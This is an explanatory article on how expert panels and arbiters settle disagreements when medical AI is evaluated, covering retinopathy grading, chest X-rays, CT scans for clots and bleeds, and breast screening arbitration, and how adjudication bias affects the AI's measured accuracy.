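Ophthalmologists who missed a microaneurysm nearly always graded too low, and those who mistook an artefact for a lesion usually graded too high. Discussion is well suited to correcting both mistakes. A reader can see a dot once a colleague points to it, and specialists who compare images learn to recognise dust on the lens because it leaves the same mark on many photographs. Telling a haemorrhage from a microaneurysm is different, because everyone sees the red dot but they disagree about what it is. If the eye has no other signs, that distinction alone determines whether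 the disease is graded mild or moderate. In these disagreements, the consensus raised the grade about as often as it lowered it.

The specialists also found that the written definitions were unclear in places, for example on whether an eye with numerous haemorrhages counted as moderate or severe. After they agreed on narrower definitions, many of their disagreements disappeared. A panel that agrees like this has adopted a common rule without learning more about the eye, and another panel could adopt a different rule.

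Graders used hard exudates, which are yellow deposits of fat leaked from damaged vessels, as a sign of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Some of the specialists referred a patient if an exudate lay within two disc diameters of the centre (a disc diameter is the width of the optic nerve head), while the protocol for the test photographs set the limit at one. The panel settled on one, but the limit was two for the photographs that the researchers used to tune the algorithm. An exudate at one and a half disc diameters therefore counted as disease in one of the project's datasets and not in the other.

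Adjudicated labels also let the researchers measure an improvement in their algorithm that majority-vote labels mostly hid. A microaneurysm might fill one pixel or less at the original resolution and nearly seven at the higher resolution. Raising the resolution hardly improved the AUC for mild or worse disease when measured against the specialists' majority vote, but improved it from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against their consensus. The higher-resolution model was probably finding microaneurysms that the majority had missed, and these counted as false alarms under the majority vote.

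### Repeating the whole procedure

Krause and colleagues used a single panel, so they could not measure whether other specialists would have reached the same consensus. In a later trial of remote discussion, five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person as before. The other four used an online tool, where the specialists took turns reviewing the disputed photographs until they agreed. Two of these four panels also filled in a form listing the features that determine the grade.

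The online panels' weighted kappa with the in-person panel was 0.948 and 0.943 without the form, and 0.921 and 0.963 with it. The form made no clear difference to this agreement, but panels that used it needed fewer rounds. These results, published in 2019, are good evidence that panels don't need to meet in person and that separate panels grade retinopathy similarly.

They are weaker evidence about any single photograph, because weighted kappa penalizes one-step differences only lightly. In the earlier study, the specialists' majority grade had a kappa of 0.91 with the consensus, even though it missed 12% of the moderate or worse cases and called nearly half of the mild ones healthy.

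Discussion may not be the only way to get repeatable grades. Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, graded 129 eyes on a finer, 12-step scale, using readers with more than ten years' experience. They compared a single reader, a majority vote of three or more, and two readers with a senior colleague to break ties, and ran each full procedure twice with different people. Weighted kappa between the two runs was above 0.8 for all three procedures and highest for the majority vote. However, the majority vote left 11% of the eyes ungraded, against 1.5% for the others. The ungraded eyes were probably the hard ones, so leaving them out may explain some of the majority vote's higher kappa. Domalpally and colleagues preferred two readers and a tie-breaker for that reason.

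In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, two graders working on 50 eyes reached a kappa of 0.91 on the international scale after eight weekly meetings in which a senior specialist settled their differences. The graders learned to apply the same standard, but a group in another hospital might learn a different one.

### Two panels for 1,100 chest X-rays

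Duggan and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with two panels drawn from separate groups of radiologists, one of four and one of five. Each panel discussed its disagreements for up to two rounds, which settled 88% of them.

The researchers then compared the panels. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for six findings, first between two single readers, then between the two panels.

| Finding | Single readers | Panels, majority vote | Panels, any one reader's "present" | Panels after discussion |
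|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy patch (airspace opacity) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lung (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Alpha improves for every finding from the first column to the last, but much of the improvement comes from having three readers instead of one. For fractures, voting raised alpha by 0.13 and discussion raised it by another 0.10. For oedema, voting added 0.07 and discussion another 0.14. For nodules, only voting helped. Discussion made almost no difference for enlarged hearts, cloudy patches or collapsed lungs.

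The panels could settle their internal disputes and still differ from each other because they required different amounts of evidence to call a finding positive. After discussion, the second panel reported more positives than the first for every finding except fractures, with 25 to 37 more cases of enlarged heart and collapsed lung and 50 to 66 more of the other three. A hospital with only one of these panels would have seen nearly unanimous labels and no sign that another panel would have used a different threshold.

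Radiologists often disagree on films like these. In the test set of CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, five radiologists independently read 500 films. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), all five reported atelectasis, partial collapse of the lung, on 32 films and ruled it out on 200. They disagreed on the other 268.

### Missed findings, thresholds and categories

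Duggan and colleagues sort the disagreements by cause. Readers may miss a finding (detection), differ about whether a faint or slight change is enough to count (thresholding), or give the same finding different names (classification).

Readers disagreed about fractures almost entirely because some of them had missed one. The first panel settled every disputed fracture as "present", so discussion had much the same effect as marking a fracture present whenever any one reader saw it. This is why the two columns in the table are so close. The panels could instead have been too easily persuaded, but this seems less likely because they read the films separately and would have had to raise false alarms on the same films to agree this much.

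Discussion had mixed results for findings that depend on a threshold. Oedema gained more from discussion than any other finding, but with agreement at 0.44, two panels still often gave different answers. Readers had to decide whether slightly prominent lung markings were normal or mild oedema, and on one film the members of each panel still disagreed with one another at the end. A measurement can settle such questions. In one dispute over whether a heart was enlarged, two readers called it normal until the third measured its width against the width of the chest and convinced them.

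Discussion settled most disputes over categories within a panel, but not consistently in favour of any one category. Readers in the first panel disagreed 51 times over whether a finding was a cloudy patch or oedema. After discussion they called 20 of these a patch, 11 oedema, 15 both and 5 neither. Agreement between panels about cloudy patches did not improve.

The panels reached opposite answers on the collapsed-lung film because they applied different thresholds, not because one panel missed the finding. In each panel, some readers had noticed a possible collapse at the top of the left lung and others had not. Discussion drew everyone's attention to the same faint mark, leaving only the question of whether it was real.

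Duggan and colleagues therefore recommend a different rule for each kind of dispute. They would count a fracture if any reader reports one. For oedema and heart size, they would write down the threshold before a panel discusses the cases. For disputes about categories, they suggest a majority vote, or another kind of scan when the possibilities look the same on film.

Discussion also fails to settle some disputes about data other than images. Schaekermann (2020), in *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, studied discussion among sleep specialists who labelled stages of sleep from recordings. In 4,543 adjudicated cases from 36 experts, the experts' backgrounds, the quality of the data and the clarity of the guidelines all contributed to the disagreements. More discussion can do little about a poor recording or a vague guideline, but a record of the discussion can still be useful.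 In another of Schaekermann's experiments, ten general doctors diagnosed difficult cases more accurately after reading specialists' discussions of them.

### Recent measurements

*Classifying COVID-19 hospitalizations in epidemiology cohort studies*, published in 2025, measured how well two reviewers agreed when the second adjudicated 139 of 1,237 hospital stays. Kappa was 0.94 for whether the patient had COVID-19 and 0.86 for pneumonia caused by it, but 0.60 for heart attacks caused by it. For heart attacks, both reviewers said yes in 4 cases and no in 128, and they split on 5. Raw agreement was 96%, but they disagreed in 5 of the 9 cases where at least one of them reported a heart attack. Kappa was 1.00 for strokes, though there were only 4.

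Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) found bigger disagreements in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, where a new panel re-graded 50 knee X-rays from a public collection. On a scale from 0 to 4 for arthritis, the original labels put 25 knees at grade 0 and 25 at grade 2 or above. A radiologist and two trainees graded the X-rays without seeing those labels, then discussed the ones where they disagreed about whether the knee was arthritic. They moved 23 of the 50 to grade 1 (doubtful) and another 5 from healthy to arthritic.

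This is weak evidence that the original labels were wrong. Before discussion, kappa among the new panel's readers was only 0.18 across the five grades, and the panel graded higher on average, so it may just have had a lower threshold. The panel also had no fixed rule for reaching a consensus, so two films that received the same set of grades from the three readers could end with different consensus grades.

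Relabeling the films weakened the evidence that AI help improves accuracy. Baltay and colleagues had asked 51 high-school students to judge the films with and without help from a deliberately imperfect program. Against the original labels, the help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. Against the new panel's labels, with the 23 doubtful films left out, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant. The smaller number of films partly explains the loss of significance, but the gain was also about half as large.

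Some differences between panels may come from the documents they follow. Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, translated four published versions of retinopathy grading into exact rules and applied them to the same annotated photographs, which removes differences in eyesight and judgement. In one public dataset, 570 eyes had a clear referral decision under both the English screening rules and a 2017 version of the international scale, and the two decisions differed for 153 of them (26.8%).

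That figure assumes that none of the retinas were thickened, which a single colour photograph cannot show. When Rovai and Rovai dropped the assumption, the English rules no longer gave a definite answer on any of the disputed eyes. A better-informed reviewer for these cases would need a scan that measures thickness. Rovai and Rovai also trained a classifier on each version's labels. On photographs where the labels differed, a classifier matched the labels it was trained on 75% to 85% of the time. So an AI rater and a human panel can disagree because they follow different rules, even when neither misreads the image.

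Experts who judge written answers may agree even less. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found an alpha of only 0.05 between pairs of medical experts checking chatbot text for errors.

### How much a second panel can reveal

The less likely a second panel is to repeat a ruling, the less we can rely on it. Suppose two panels answer a yes/no question about the same images and disagree on 10% of them. One panel must be wrong on each of those images, so their error rates average at least 5%. Even a perfect AI would therefore average at most 95% accuracy when scored against each panel.

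The same reasoning works for disputes between an AI and human raters. Let a be the probability that a panel rules correctly, whichever side is right, and suppose that two equally good panels make their mistakes independently. They give the same ruling if both are right or both are wrong, so the share of rulings that the second panel repeats is

r = a² + (1 − a)², which rearranges to 2a − 1 = √(2r − 1).

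The left-hand side, 2a − 1, is the factor by which adjudicators' mistakes shrink the AI's apparent lead or deficit. The repeat rate gives an estimate of it without anyone knowing the right answers:

| Second panel repeats the ruling | Each panel is right | Apparent lead as a share of the true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% |
| 80% | 89% | 77% |
| 68% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | none |

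In the earlier example, adjudicators backed the AI on 118 of 200 disputes, which gave it an apparent lead of 3.6 points. If a second panel repeated 68% of those rulings, the true lead would probably be nearer 6 points. If it repeated only about 50%, the rulings would give almost no information about who was right.

Researchers need to measure the repeat rate on the disputed cases, because easy cases raise the figure for a whole dataset. Baltay and colleagues' panel had a kappa of 0.38 for the presence of arthritis across all 50 films, but 0.52 across the 27 left after the doubtful ones were removed.

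The calculation also assumes that a panel is no better at recognising a correct human than a correct AI, and that the two panels do not share mistakes. Panels that tend to make the same mistakes can give the same ruling every time and both be wrong.

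## CT scans: reviewers who see what the AI flagged

Krause and colleagues' specialists graded every photograph, so the algorithm had no influence on which ones they discussed. Hospitals that test software on thousands of CT scans can rarely have specialists review every scan. They usually send reviewers only the scans on which the software and the original report differ, and often show them both answers.

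Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) did this for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed AI algorithm*. Radiologists look for these clots on a CT scan taken just after an injection of contrast dye, which makes flowing blood look bright and a clot look like a dark gap. The researchers ran an algorithm from the company Aidoc on the scans of 3,316 consecutive patients at a Dutch academic hospital. A radiologist or trainee had already reported each scan without help from the algorithm.

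The algorithm and the report both found a clot on 633 scans and both found none on 2,588. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues took these shared answers as the truth. A chest radiologist and a medical doctor independently reviewed the other 95 scans, with access to the images, the report and the AI output. If they disagreed, a cardiothoracic radiologist with the same information decided. Their rulings were these:

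| | Reviewers found a clot | Reviewers found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI reported a clot | 60 | 2 |
| Only the radiologist reported a clot | 23 | 9 |

The reviewers sided with the AI on 69 scans and with the radiologist on 25. These add up to 94, so the published counts leave one disputed scan unaccounted for. Against the resulting standard, the AI had a sensitivity of 96.8% and the radiology reports 91.6%. Specificity was 99.9% for the AI and 99.7% for the reports. Both differences were statistically significant.

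### What the rulings support

Langius-Wiffen and colleagues argue that errors shared by the AI and the report would not have affected the comparison. They are right about which did better, provided the rulings are correct. Regardless of any shared errors, the AI was right on 44 more scans than the radiologists, a lead in accuracy of 1.3 points (95% interval about 0.8 to 1.9), and it found 37 more clots.

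The four percentages are less certain. If 1% of the 2,588 scans that both the AI and the reports called negative contained a clot, sensitivity would be about 93% for the AI and 88% for the reports. If 10% of the 633 scans that both called positive had no clot, the AI's specificity would fall to 97.6%, and the share of its positive results that were correct would fall from 99.7% to about 91%.

False positives on that scale are possible. In an Irish study described by NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, three chest radiologists re-read 174 scans that colleagues had reported as positive, and all three found no clot on 45 of them (26%). According to ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, they rejected 59% of the reported clots in the subsegmental arteries, the smallest branches radiologists assess, while the figure was 15% in another study. Nobody measured the Dutch rate,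 but it should be lower than the Irish one because an algorithm had also flagged the 633 scans.

The best evidence on shared misses comes from a London hospital group. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings of Pulmonary Embolism*, Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025) tested another Aidoc program, which looks for clots on chest scans ordered for other reasons. It flagged 93 of 5,042 scans. Two radiologists who had not seen its results reviewed those 93 and a random 107 of the scans it had cleared, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed clots on 81 of the flagged scans and found clots on 3 of the 106 cleared scans that were good enough to judge.

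Ambrogio and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96.4% (81 out of 84) for the whole set. This counts the 4,842 unreviewed scans as free of clots, although 3 of the 106 randomly sampled scans that the program had cleared contained one. If that rate holds for all the cleared scans, the program missed about 140 and its sensitivity was 37%. The sample is small, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 17% to 74%. One of the three misses was a chronic web, a remnant of an old clot, and another was a tumour growing into the artery. Even if only the third counts as a miss, the estimate is about 63%.

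Researchers take this shortcut because radiologists have limited time. Ambrogio and colleagues had no funding and too few staff, and chose 200 scans as a compromise between useful statistics and their radiologists' work-life balance. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues, 2026), a study at three hospitals in Xinjiang, a radiologist took 5.3 minutes on average to read a scan for clots. At that speed, each reviewer would need about 8 hours for the 95 Dutch disputes and another 280 for the 3,221 agreements. A random sample of 300 shared negatives would take about 26 hours. If those 300 contained no clots, the researchers could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the shared negatives did, which would put the AI's sensitivity at 93% or more.

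### Reviewers who know both answers

The Dutch reviewers knew that every scan was disputed, and they could see which answer came from the AI. Anchoring on that answer could have inflated the AI's share of the rulings. If the AI and the radiologist were each right on 47 of the 94 disputes, then even if the reviewers backed the AI every time it was right, they would also have had to back it on 22 of the 47 scans where the radiologist was right to reach 69 rulings for the AI. That would be a strong bias, and the reviewers did overrule the AI 25 times, so its lead at this hospital is probably real, though it may be smaller than reported.

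The near absence of false alarms is harder to accept. The reviewers upheld 60 of the 62 clots that only the AI reported. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues cite an earlier test of the same algorithm on 1,202 scans from three other hospitals, where its specificity was 95.8% and the radiologists' was 99.1%. The reviewer in that test could also see the AI output, so visibility alone doesn't explain the difference. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues suggest the sample size and the proportion of patients with clots as explanations. Clot size may matter too, since 46 of the 60 clots that the radiologists missed were subsegmental, as were 16 of the 23 that the AI missed. In *Gallium-68 Ventilation/Perfusion PET-CT and CT Pulmonary Angiography for Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis*, readers of the same CT scans reached a kappa of only 0.39, mainly because they disagreed about clots of this size. A visible AI mark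 can influence a reviewer most on such cases.

A much larger American study had the opposite result. Two trade publications, DOTmed and RT, appear to describe the same study, in which the AI and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of more than 32,000 scans. Thoracic radiologists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original radiologists in 88.7% of them. But the original radiologists had used the AI while reading, so they could accept its correct alarms before writing their reports. This removed many of the disagreements that reviewers would have decided in the AI's favor. The Dutch radiologists did not see the AI's output, so their misses remained among the disagreements. The share of disagreements decided in an AI's favor therefore depends on whether the human raters had already seen its output.

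Reviewers can also favor a colleague's judgment. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a program's findings differed from the written report on 546 of 650 scans, and one thoracic radiologist agreed with the report on all but two of those. The program may have been wrong nearly every time, but a reviewer who defers to written reports would give much the same result. Control cases with the sources hidden would help distinguish these explanations.

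There are practical reasons to show reviewers both answers. A subsegmental clot can occupy a tiny part of a scan with hundreds of slices, and reviewers who don't know where to look may miss it again. They may also need the radiologist's report to confirm that the radiologist and the AI disagreed. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, researchers used a language program to find clots mentioned in the reports of 1,534 heart scans. The program's results disagreed with the AI's in 17 cases, and a second reading confirmed a clot in 12. In two of those 12, the radiologist had reported the clot but the program had missed it. Researchers could meet both needs by checking the reports separately and marking every disputed spot the same way, whether the AI or the radiologist had reported it.

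### Five readers for each brain scan

Adding first readers reduces the number of errors they all share. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms for detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) used 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital, where an on-call doctor, usually a trainee, reads each scan first and a certified radiologist reads it again within a few days. The researchers ran three commercial algorithms for detecting bleeding on the same scans. A general radiologist with seven years' experience then reviewed all 385 scans that any of the five readers had called positive or inconclusive, and a neuroradiologist decided any that remained uncertain. They confirmed 176 bleeds. Nobody reviewed the other 3,517 scans, which all five readers had called negative.

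| Reader | Bleeds found, of 176 | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 152 | 86.4% | 21 |
| Second doctor | 168 | 95.5% | 17 |
| Aidoc | 159 | 90.3% | 39 |
| Algorithm B | 112 | 63.6% | 94 |
| Algorithm A | 108 | 61.4% | 105 |

This design is stronger than the Dutch one because the reviewers also checked scans that several readers had called positive, so they could catch shared false alarms. The comparison between readers is valid no matter how many bleeds all five missed. Aidoc found 5% more bleeds than the first doctor and 5% fewer than the second.

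The sensitivities still depend on which readers took part. Only the algorithms found the eight bleeds that the second doctor missed. Without the algorithms, the standard would have contained 168 bleeds and the second doctor's sensitivity would have been 100%. With Aidoc as the only algorithm, it would have contained 174 bleeds and the doctor's sensitivity would have been 96.6%. A sixth reader might have found more bleeds and lowered it further.

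Järlevi and colleagues think the five readers are unlikely to have missed a clinically significant bleed. They acknowledge that shared misses could slightly inflate specificity and the share of negative results that are correct. But shared misses could inflate sensitivity much more, because it is calculated from only 176 bleeds. If 1% of the 3,517 unreviewed scans contained a bleed, the second doctor's sensitivity would be about 80% and Aidoc's about 75%. There is some reason to suspect shared misses, because Aidoc found 93% of the bleeds the first doctor had found but only 71% of those the first doctor had missed. Bleeds that are hard for people therefore tend to be hard for the algorithm too. The bleeds people missed were mostly thin layers of blood over the top of the brain.

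Järlevi and colleagues also estimate that the first doctor and Aidoc together would find 96.0% of bleeds with no extra false alarms. They present this as an upper limit, and it assumes that the doctor accepts every correct alarm and rejects every false one. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues conclude that AI help can prevent missed clots, but this requires a similar assumption because no radiologist in their study used the AI while reporting.

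### Scans that nobody could decide

Tudi and colleagues had three senior radiologists review every scan and settle differences by discussion, so agreements with the AI were checked too. But they excluded any scan on which the panel could not confidently reach a consensus, to keep uncertain cases from biasing the results.

Removing such cases makes all raters look better, because raters most often get these cases wrong or disagree about them. In *Interobserver Agreement between On-Call Radiology Resident and General Radiologist Interpretations*, trainees and senior radiologists each read 694 scans for lung clots and called 11% to 12% indeterminate. They disagreed on 8.6% of all the scans, but on only 3.5% of those that both had called either positive or negative. *A systematic review of the clinical effectiveness of 64-slice or higher computed tomography*, which covers scans of the heart's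 arteries, calls excluding equivocal results the least preferred approach because it can favour the test.

Forcing an expert panel to answer yes or no can bias the measured accuracy of a test. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) describe a simulation of this bias in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, a volume of conference abstracts.

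Researchers can instead keep the undecided cases and calculate the best and worst results they allow. Tudi and colleagues recruited 630 patients and analysed 600, excluding undecided cases, scans with severe artefacts and scans that the AI could not process. Their sensitivities and specificities imply that the AI was right on about 81% of the 600 and the radiologists reading alone on about 90%. (The paper elsewhere reports only 43 errors by the AI, which doesn't fit those figures.) Even if the AI had been right on all 30 missing scans and the radiologists wrong on all of them, the radiologists would still lead by about 86% to 82%. The exclusions cannot have changed which was more accurate, but they could have raised the radiologists' accuracy by as much as 4 points.

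### A second look or a better image

All the reviewers so far reread the same scan the first reader had seen, so they could not find anything that did not show up on it. In X-ray studies, reviewers can also check a CT scan of the same patient, which reveals many fractures and nodules that are faint or invisible on the X-ray.

Huang and colleagues compared their 11 hand-picked rib-fracture cases with CT scans from the same visit, which supported the AI's finding in 7. In all 11, only the AI had reported a fracture, so no ruling could have lowered its sensitivity. Nobody checked the 148 cases in which only the radiologist's report listed a fracture. Counting the 7 as correct would raise the AI's sensitivity from 74.4% to 74.7%. Huang and colleagues kept the radiologists' reports as the standard, partly because changing the standard after the study could introduce bias. They could not check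 every dispute because many patients had no CT scan, and the radiation, cost and logistics rule out scanning everyone.

Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, avoided hand-picking cases by including all eligible patients at a Turkish emergency department who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan within four hours. An emergency physician read all 920 X-rays without seeing the AI output or the CT scan. The CT report then settled every case, including those on which the AI and the physician agreed, so the study also detected errors that both made, which the other designs miss.

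The table shows the sensitivity that they measured and, in brackets, what it would have been if CT had settled only the disputes:

| Finding | Present on CT | Missed by both | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 65 | 1 | 90.8% (92.2%) | 50.8% (51.6%) |
| Rib fracture | 101 | 10 | 77.2% (85.7%) | 46.5% (51.6%) |
| Nodule or mass | 98 | 22 | 63.3% (81.6%) | 32.7% (42.1%) |

Checking only the disputes would hardly have changed the result for collapsed lungs, but it would have added 18 percentage points to the AI's sensitivity for nodules. The physician's figures would have risen too, and the AI would have stayed ahead on all three findings.

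Some findings on a CT scan leave no trace on the X-ray, and missing them is not a reading error. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) therefore had radiologists, blinded to the AI output, look for each CT finding on the matching X-ray. The radiologists judged that 46% of the fractures and 75% of the nodules were not apparent there, and the study excluded these from the analysis. A program that found every remaining fracture would score 100%, though it would have found only 54% of the fractures in these patients. The 54% matters to a doctor deciding whether a clear X-ray is reassuring, while the 100% is a fairer measure of how well the program reads X-rays. However, the rule also excludes any fracture that a program detects but the radiologists cannot see on the X-ray, so the program gets no credit for finding it.

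CT does not remove the problem of selection either. Damar and Yaman studied patients whose doctors had ordered a scan, and emergency doctors at the hospital could see the AI's results in their image viewer. If an AI flag sometimes prompted the scan, fractures the AI flagged were more likely to enter the study than fractures it missed, which would make its sensitivity look too high.

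## Breast screening: checking the arbiters against biopsies

Damar and Yaman could compare X-rays with CT scans only for patients whose doctors had ordered one. In breast screening, doctors take a tissue sample, or biopsy, when they suspect cancer, and women whose cancer the screening missed usually fall ill later. Researchers can use these outcomes to check the adjudicators' rulings as well as the AI's answers.

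Britain's screening programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two readers each examine the mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. At some centres, arbiters (a third reader or a small panel) review only the cases where the two readers disagree. At others, they review every case where one or both readers want to recall the woman.

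In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a consensus meeting discusses any that either of them scores above the lowest level of suspicion. Over the screening programme's first 20 years, according to *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, radiologists discussed 7% of examinations, recalled 3.2% and found cancer in 0.56%. If an AI replaces one of the two readers or joins them as a third, the arbiters at the meeting also rule on disagreements between the AI and a radiologist.

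### Which flags the Stockholm panel believed

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) analysed the consensus discussions in a Stockholm screening trial of 54,991 women. Two radiologists and a program from the company Lunit independently read every mammogram. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Biopsies then showed which of the recalled women had cancer.

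| Who flagged the mammogram | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers as a share of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

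The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman when only one radiologist had flagged her as when only the AI had. Scoring the AI by the panel's rulings would therefore have made its lone flags look much less reliable than a radiologist's. But the AI's lone flags led to 19 cancers and the radiologists' to 9, from almost the same number of women. That difference could be chance (p is about 0.06), but it is much clearer where two readers had flagged the mammogram. The panel recalled 360 women whom both radiologists had flagged and found 9 cancers, but it found 61 among 244 women whom the AI and one radiologist had flagged.

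Of the 235 cancers in the table, the AI flagged 217 and the average radiologist flagged 181. The AI also flagged more women, 3,002 compared with 2,358 for the average radiologist. The 235 exclude any cancers among the women the panel chose not to recall, 1,800 of whom only the AI had flagged.

Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the radiologists relied more on a colleague's flag than on the AI's. They also allow for another explanation, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that the AI flags mammograms whose signs are less obvious to a radiologist. Grimm's (2025) editorial, published with the analysis, is titled *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*.

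A high share of cancers among recalled women does not prove that the panel held the AI to a stricter standard. A panel that recalled every woman whose chance of cancer it put above 2%, whoever flagged her, could get results like Stockholm's without any bias. If the cases flagged only by the AI were mostly harmless marks with a few unmistakable tumours among them, the panel would recall few of those women and find cancer in many of the ones it recalled. If the cases flagged only by a radiologist were mostly doubtful ones just above 2%, the panel would recall many women and find cancer in few.

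If the panel had recalled 14.2% of the women whom only the AI flagged, it would have recalled 182 more women. At the same yield of 22%, it would have found 40 more cancers, but the panel had presumably already picked the most suspicious mammograms, so the real number is probably lower. Estimating it requires follow-up data on the women the panel did not recall, which the researchers were still waiting for when they published.

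### Following the dismissed women for three years

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, avoided the wait by using old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months. They paired the original first reader's decision with the original second reader's and, separately, with a Google program's. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the resulting 8,732 cases. They saw the current and previous mammograms, the first reader's opinion, and either the second reader's opinion or the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas.

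By 39 months, 723 of the women had cancer. The original screening had found 352 of these. Another 136 were interval cancers, which cause symptoms before the next screening, and 235 came to light at the next screening round. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: recalled after arbitration |
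|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at this screening (352) | 352 | 326 (93%) | 349 | 325 (93%) |
| Interval cancer (136) | 21 | 8 (38%) | 44 | 12 (27%) |
| Found at next round (235) | 30 | 13 (43%) | 80 | 19 (24%) |
| No cancer (44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,570 (40%) | about 5,300 | about 1,440 (27%) |

Before arbitration, the human and the AI together had flagged 70 more cancers than the two humans. After arbitration, the lead was 9, which could be due to chance. The arbiters' own inconsistency was larger. When they worked from the same two human opinions as the original screening, they dismissed 26 cancers that the original screening had found.

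The arbiters recalled nearly all the women whose cancers the original screening had found. But they did no better than chance at separating women whose cancer appeared later from healthy women. Of the women flagged in the human-and-AI pairing, the arbiters recalled 25% of those with later cancers and 27% of those without cancer. When both readers were human, they recalled 41% and 40%. The AI's flags were somewhat informative, since it marked something on 28% of the mammograms that preceded a later cancer and on only 7% of healthy women's.

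In the earlier formula for adjudicators' mistakes, a is then about equal to 1 − h, so the rulings give almost no evidence about the AI on cancers that humans find hard to see. A researcher who treated the rulings as the truth would have counted most of the AI's correct flags on these cancers as false alarms.

Earlier evaluations had to guess what arbiters would do. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same Google program on 115,973 women. They calculated that replacing a human reader with the program before arbitration would raise detection from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women at centres that arbitrate every recall. With real arbiters, Warren and colleagues measured a rise from 7.6 to 7.8, which was not statistically significant.

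*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) simulated arbitration by reusing past decisions. If the AI flagged a woman whom both original readers had cleared, the simulation cleared her too, so it could never credit the AI with finding a cancer that both readers had missed. Warren and colleagues' arbiters behaved more like this simulation than like one in which every correct flag leads to a recall.

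### Why the arbiters dismissed correct flags

The arbiters dismissed the AI's flags for 93 women with cancer. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 appeared at the next round. Xi and Golden (2026) describe these rulings as mistakes in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, an account from Google, which developed the program.

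Many of them were partly correct, though. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 cases the AI had not marked the cancer correctly, so arbiters who rejected its boxes were right to do so but still missed the woman's cancer. In 24 cases the AI marked only the cancer, and in 20 it marked the cancer along with other areas. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one of them.

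The arbiters' extra information may also have misled them. The program doesn't use earlier mammograms, but the arbiters do, and a spot that has not changed in three years is usually harmless. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women whose disputes involved the AI. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbiters sometimes overruled the AI because they saw no change, or because they knew it had not used the earlier images.

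*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 women in Aberdeen who had normal double reading, in which nobody saw the AI's output. When the AI flagged a woman whom the readers had decided not to recall, two or three senior readers looked again with the AI's marks in front of them. They reviewed 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. An arbiter had already dismissed four of the 11 women with these cancers before the AI's marks were available.

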